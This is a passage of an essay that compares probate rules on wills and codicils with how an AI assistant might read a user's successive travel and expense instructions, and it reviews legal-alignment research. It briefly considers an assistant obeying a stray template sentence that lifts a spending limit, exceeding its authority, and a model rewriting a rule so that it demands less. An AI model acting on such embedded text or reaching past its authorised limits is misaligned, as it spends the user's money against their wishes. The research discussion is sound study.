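By September, "my manager" could mean Victor or Priya. An integrated reader who applied republication, as a California court did in *In re Estate of Ladd*, would give the January brief the date of Nadia's message about PDFs, so the copy would go to Priya. Under the stack, the January layer keeps its date, which suggests the copy should go to Victor.

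Many people would say the date doesn't matter, because "my manager" means whoever has the job when the report goes out, and Nadia probably meant that. But if the assistant copied Victor in last Monday, "keep everything else as it is" could also sound like approval of that. Under a consolidated text, the report goes to Priya if each version has repeated the words "my manager". If the assistant replaced them with Victor's name in February, which was accurate then, Nadia's expenses will keep going to a man who no longer has a reason to see them.

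| After | Override stack | Integrated reading | Consolidated text | Probate case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Economy; $500 limit; Friday report to Victor | Same | Same | None |
| February | Economy; $500 limit; Monday report to Victor | Same | Same | *Hearle v. Hicks* |
| March | Business class allowed on long flights, economy on others; $500 limit; Monday report to Victor | Same, but the limit is doubtful for long flights | Same, with whatever limit the assistant writes in for long flights | *Barrett v Hammond* |
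| April | Receipts layout only | March terms and receipts layout | March terms and receipts layout, if the assistant disregards the last line | *Goods of Oswald* |
| May, with the template's last line deleted | March terms and receipts layout | Unchanged | Unchanged | *Estate of Kuralt* |
| June | Economy on all flights; rest unchanged | Economy on all flights, or no rule for long ones if the English rule applies; rest unchanged | Economy on all flights, if the assistant can tell what applied before March; rest unchanged | *Goods of Hodgkinson* |
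| September | June terms; report as a PDF to Victor | June terms; report as a PDF to Priya | June terms; report as a PDF to Priya, or to Victor if the text names him | *Re Hardyman* |

### Choosing between the rules

The best argument for the stack is that Nadia can predict what it will do. She only needs to know which message came last on a subject, and she can undo a change by deleting it. Most people in Hirsch's surveys expected wills to work that way.

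The April template is the main objection to the stack, because the stack gives a stray sentence the same force as a considered instruction. A defender could answer that only words Nadia types herself should count as layers. That would exclude the template, but also an email from the travel desk that she forwards with the words "do this from now on". Once the assistant has to judge which text she has adopted as her own, the stack becomes less predictable.

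The stack also works badly when a later instruction can't take effect. Suppose Nadia asks for her reports through a company portal that turns out not to exist. The newest layer on delivery can't be followed, so no report goes out. *In re the Estate of Saks* cites an earlier case in which a widow's codicil tried to give a share of property to people she had no power to choose. The failed gift did not revoke the valid one in her will. Judge Finch called revocation by inconsistency "never anything but a rule of necessity". An integrated reader would keep emailing the reports.

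The integrated reading does best with the April and September messages, where the literal result is furthest from what Nadia probably wanted. It works by giving the assistant discretion, but careful readers with discretion can reach different conclusions. Six judges split evenly over Joseph Henderson's codicil, and two good assistants could easily disagree about whether the March message lifted the spending limit. Nadia may not find out which view her assistant took until she sees her card statement.

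A consolidated text is the easiest of the three for Nadia to check, since she can read one page and correct it. But each rewrite can lose something. In *Birks v Birks* (1865), a testator crossed out one clause of his will and asked a friend to copy the will without it. The friend accidentally left out several other clauses, the testator executed the copy, and nobody noticed the omissions until he died. The court could admit both wills to probate because they were consistent, the new one had no revocation clause, and he had kept the old one.

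A rewritten text can also repeat an earlier error. The High Court judgment on Robert Black's will describes typed summaries found among the couple's papers. The 1998 summary divided the residue into fifty parts, but someone crossed out "fifty" and wrote "fifty-two". The 2003 summary went back to fifty.

Even a perfect copy may not have the same effect as the original. In an 1878 case that the High Court discusses in *Lamothe*, a testator made two wills that differed only in their dates and witnesses. Some gifts to charity were valid under the earlier will but would have failed under the later one. Similarly, rewriting Nadia's brief word for word could change who "my manager" refers to.

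### When lawyers recommend a new will

Testators who change their minds face a similar choice, and solicitors usually advise a codicil only for something small. The law firm Girlings suggests a codicil for adding an executor or altering a sum of money, and a new will if the client wants several changes, wants to change who receives the residue or already has a codicil. Which?'s *Change your Will* gives similar advice to anyone with more than one codicil. The British government's *Update your will* says there is no limit on the number of codicils but recommends a new will for major changes. It adds that the new will should revoke the earlier ones and the testator should destroy the old will.

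In *Should I write a new will or make a codicil?*, the solicitor Linda Cummins explains that a codicil can be cheaper and quicker than a new will, but that it can go missing, and people who add one may not review the rest of the will. Taylor (2025) says in *Codicils. Why We Recommend a New Will Every Time?* that her firm no longer prepares codicils, however minor the change. Painda writes in *Codicils within Multiple Wills and the Complexity Between Them* that codicils are becoming less common in Canada too, because new documents are now easy to produce.

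Firms that charge for wills have an interest in recommending new ones. One of Taylor's reasons, that people dispute whether a codicil was properly executed, applies equally to a new will. The point about reviewing the whole document is stronger. Black's codicil also added a clause about charities that had ceased to exist, although his will already had one in slightly different words. Anyone retyping the whole will would have had a good chance of noticing both the duplicate and the outdated total.

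An AI assistant can rewrite the brief with almost no effort, so it lacks the usual reason for a codicil, which is to avoid redoing the whole will. But a testator has at least an occasion to read a new will when signing it in front of two witnesses, while Nadia may never open a brief that her assistant rewrites in the background.

The advice to destroy the old document suits her less well. Destroying it stops an executor from finding two conflicting wills, but in *Birks* the missing clauses could be recovered only because the old will survived. An assistant can keep old versions without acting on them, much as Zhu's ReBIND stores withdrawn instructions where the model can't access them.

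### Nadia can answer questions

An executor has to work from the papers, whereas Nadia can usually settle a doubt in a minute. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification. They suggest testing how often AI assistants ask about their instructions and whether they exceed their authority in unfamiliar situations.

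An assistant that asked about all six messages would be tiresome. The assistant doesn't need to ask about the February message. The May remark matters only when a booking costs between $500 and $800, so a question about it can wait until then. If the assistant is inclined to obey the template's last line, it should ask at once, because obeying it would remove a spending limit. Before the first long business-class booking, the assistant should ask whether the limit still applies.

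Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If the assistant forgets that reports moved to Monday, Nadia gets one on Friday and is mildly annoyed. If it keeps using the March permission after she withdraws it in June, it could spend $2,400 on a ticket she told it not to buy. Neither the stack nor the integrated reading accounts for this difference, because both depend only on the content of the messages, not on the consequences of misreading them.

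This is a reason to depart from probate in one respect. Suppose Nadia had written in May, "I'm having second thoughts about business class." Under the rule in *Frechie's Estate*, doubtful words would not revoke a clear permission. The rule makes sense for wills, because a beneficiary who wrongly loses a gift can't go back to the testator. But Nadia can renew a permission at any time, so the assistant should stop using the permission and ask her.

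But stopping isn't always safer. If Nadia had allowed the assistant to renew her travel insurance and then made a vague remark about the cost, letting the policy lapse could be much worse than renewing it. The assistant needs some idea of which mistake she could correct.

The experiments on relapse, including StateWise, don't measure any of this, because a relapse in them never cost the user any money.

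### Proposals to use legal interpretation

Several researchers have proposed using legal methods to interpret instructions to AI systems. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) notes that people writing prompts, like the parties to a contract, can't foresee every situation. He argues that legal standards can help people communicate inherently vague goals. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo compares the study of how judges should decide cases with the effort to make AI systems conform to human values, since both try to guide future decisions through written language.

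*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 56 principles from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The researchers turned the principles into rules such as "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue". Five openly available models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations followed the rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

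The researchers then took 5,000 conversations and the five rules that caused the most disagreement. They asked the models to judge each response with no guidance and then under each of 12 reading strategies adapted from legal practice. These strategies included reading the rule narrowly and reading it broadly in light of its purpose.

They measured disagreement by entropy, which is calculated from the share *p* of judges giving each answer:

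*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*H* is 0 if all five models agree. For a yes-or-no judgment, it is about 0.72 if they split four to one and about 0.97 if they split three to two. Average entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models had no guidance. Many strategies helped with the rule about assumptions, but only a few did with one about desiring humanity's benefit.

In a second experiment, a model rewrote five rules to reduce disagreement between the 12 strategies, and a single judge model applied all the strategies. One rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and other cruelty. The new version required it to "not promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

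Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a response that says nothing about torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The rewriting may have produced agreement partly because the new rule requires less, which is a risk with any consolidated text. An assistant consolidating Nadia's brief, for example, could make it clear by leaving out the instruction that was hard to apply.

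Five models could also agree that "I may raise the limit" means $800 and all be wrong. He and colleagues accept that consistency does not guarantee the result the rule's author intended. They tested one rule at a time, so no later instruction could displace an earlier one. Their results support telling a model how to read an unclear rule, but they don't show which of the three rules suits Nadia's messages.

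Kolt and colleagues survey the wider field and answer several objections. One objection is that law is ambiguous and contested. They reply that every instruction in ordinary language has this problem, and that courts at least have partial remedies, such as precedent and established rules of interpretation. Another objection is that an AI system might follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. They propose training systems in accepted legal reasoning as well as the content of the law, but concede that current models' limited legal reasoning is a major obstacle.

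The first reply is fair but incomplete, because established rules of interpretation rest on assumptions about the people who write the documents. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is AI Alignment Missing an Interpretive Layer?*, proposes giving models a ranked set of such rules for reading prompts. The results would depend heavily on which rules were chosen. An assistant that presumed legacies in separate papers add up, for example, would send the food bank £70 a month when its principal probably meant £20.
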